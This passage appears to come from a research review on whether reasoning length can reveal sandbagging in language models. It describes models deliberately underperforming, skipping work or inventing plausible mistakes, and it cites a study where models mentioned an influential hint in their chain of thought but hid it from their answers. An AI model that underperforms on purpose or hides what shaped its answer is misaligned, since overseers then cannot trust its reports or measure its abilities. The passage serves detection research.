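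### Reasoning length and restarts

No published study appears to have used reasoning length, looping or restarts to detect sandbagging. The closest evidence comes from *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), which examined cases where a hint in the prompt had influenced a reasoning model. In 55.4 percent of these cases, the model mentioned the hint in its chain of thought but not in its answer. These chains were about as long as those where the answer did mention the hint, and a comparison across ten models found no significant difference, so length gave no sign of this kind of concealment.

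Token limits distorted even this comparison, because an answer that is cut off early has less chance to mention the hint. About 6.5 percent of the outputs had reached their limit, and 65.6 percent of those counted as cases where only the chain of thought mentioned the hint.

It isn't clear whether sandbagging would make an attempt longer or shorter. A model that skips the work would stop early, while one that solves the problem and then invents a plausible mistake would need extra tokens. Honest failures can also be unusually long, as Zhai and colleagues found, or unusually short, as Bulut found.

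A fair test would compare the lengths of failed attempts at the same problem under different stakes, as with success rates. If a warning about high scores changed their typical length, inability alone would not explain the change. Haroen and colleagues already gave Kimi K2.6 the same questions with and without such a warning, so a similar experiment could also record lengths with little extra work.
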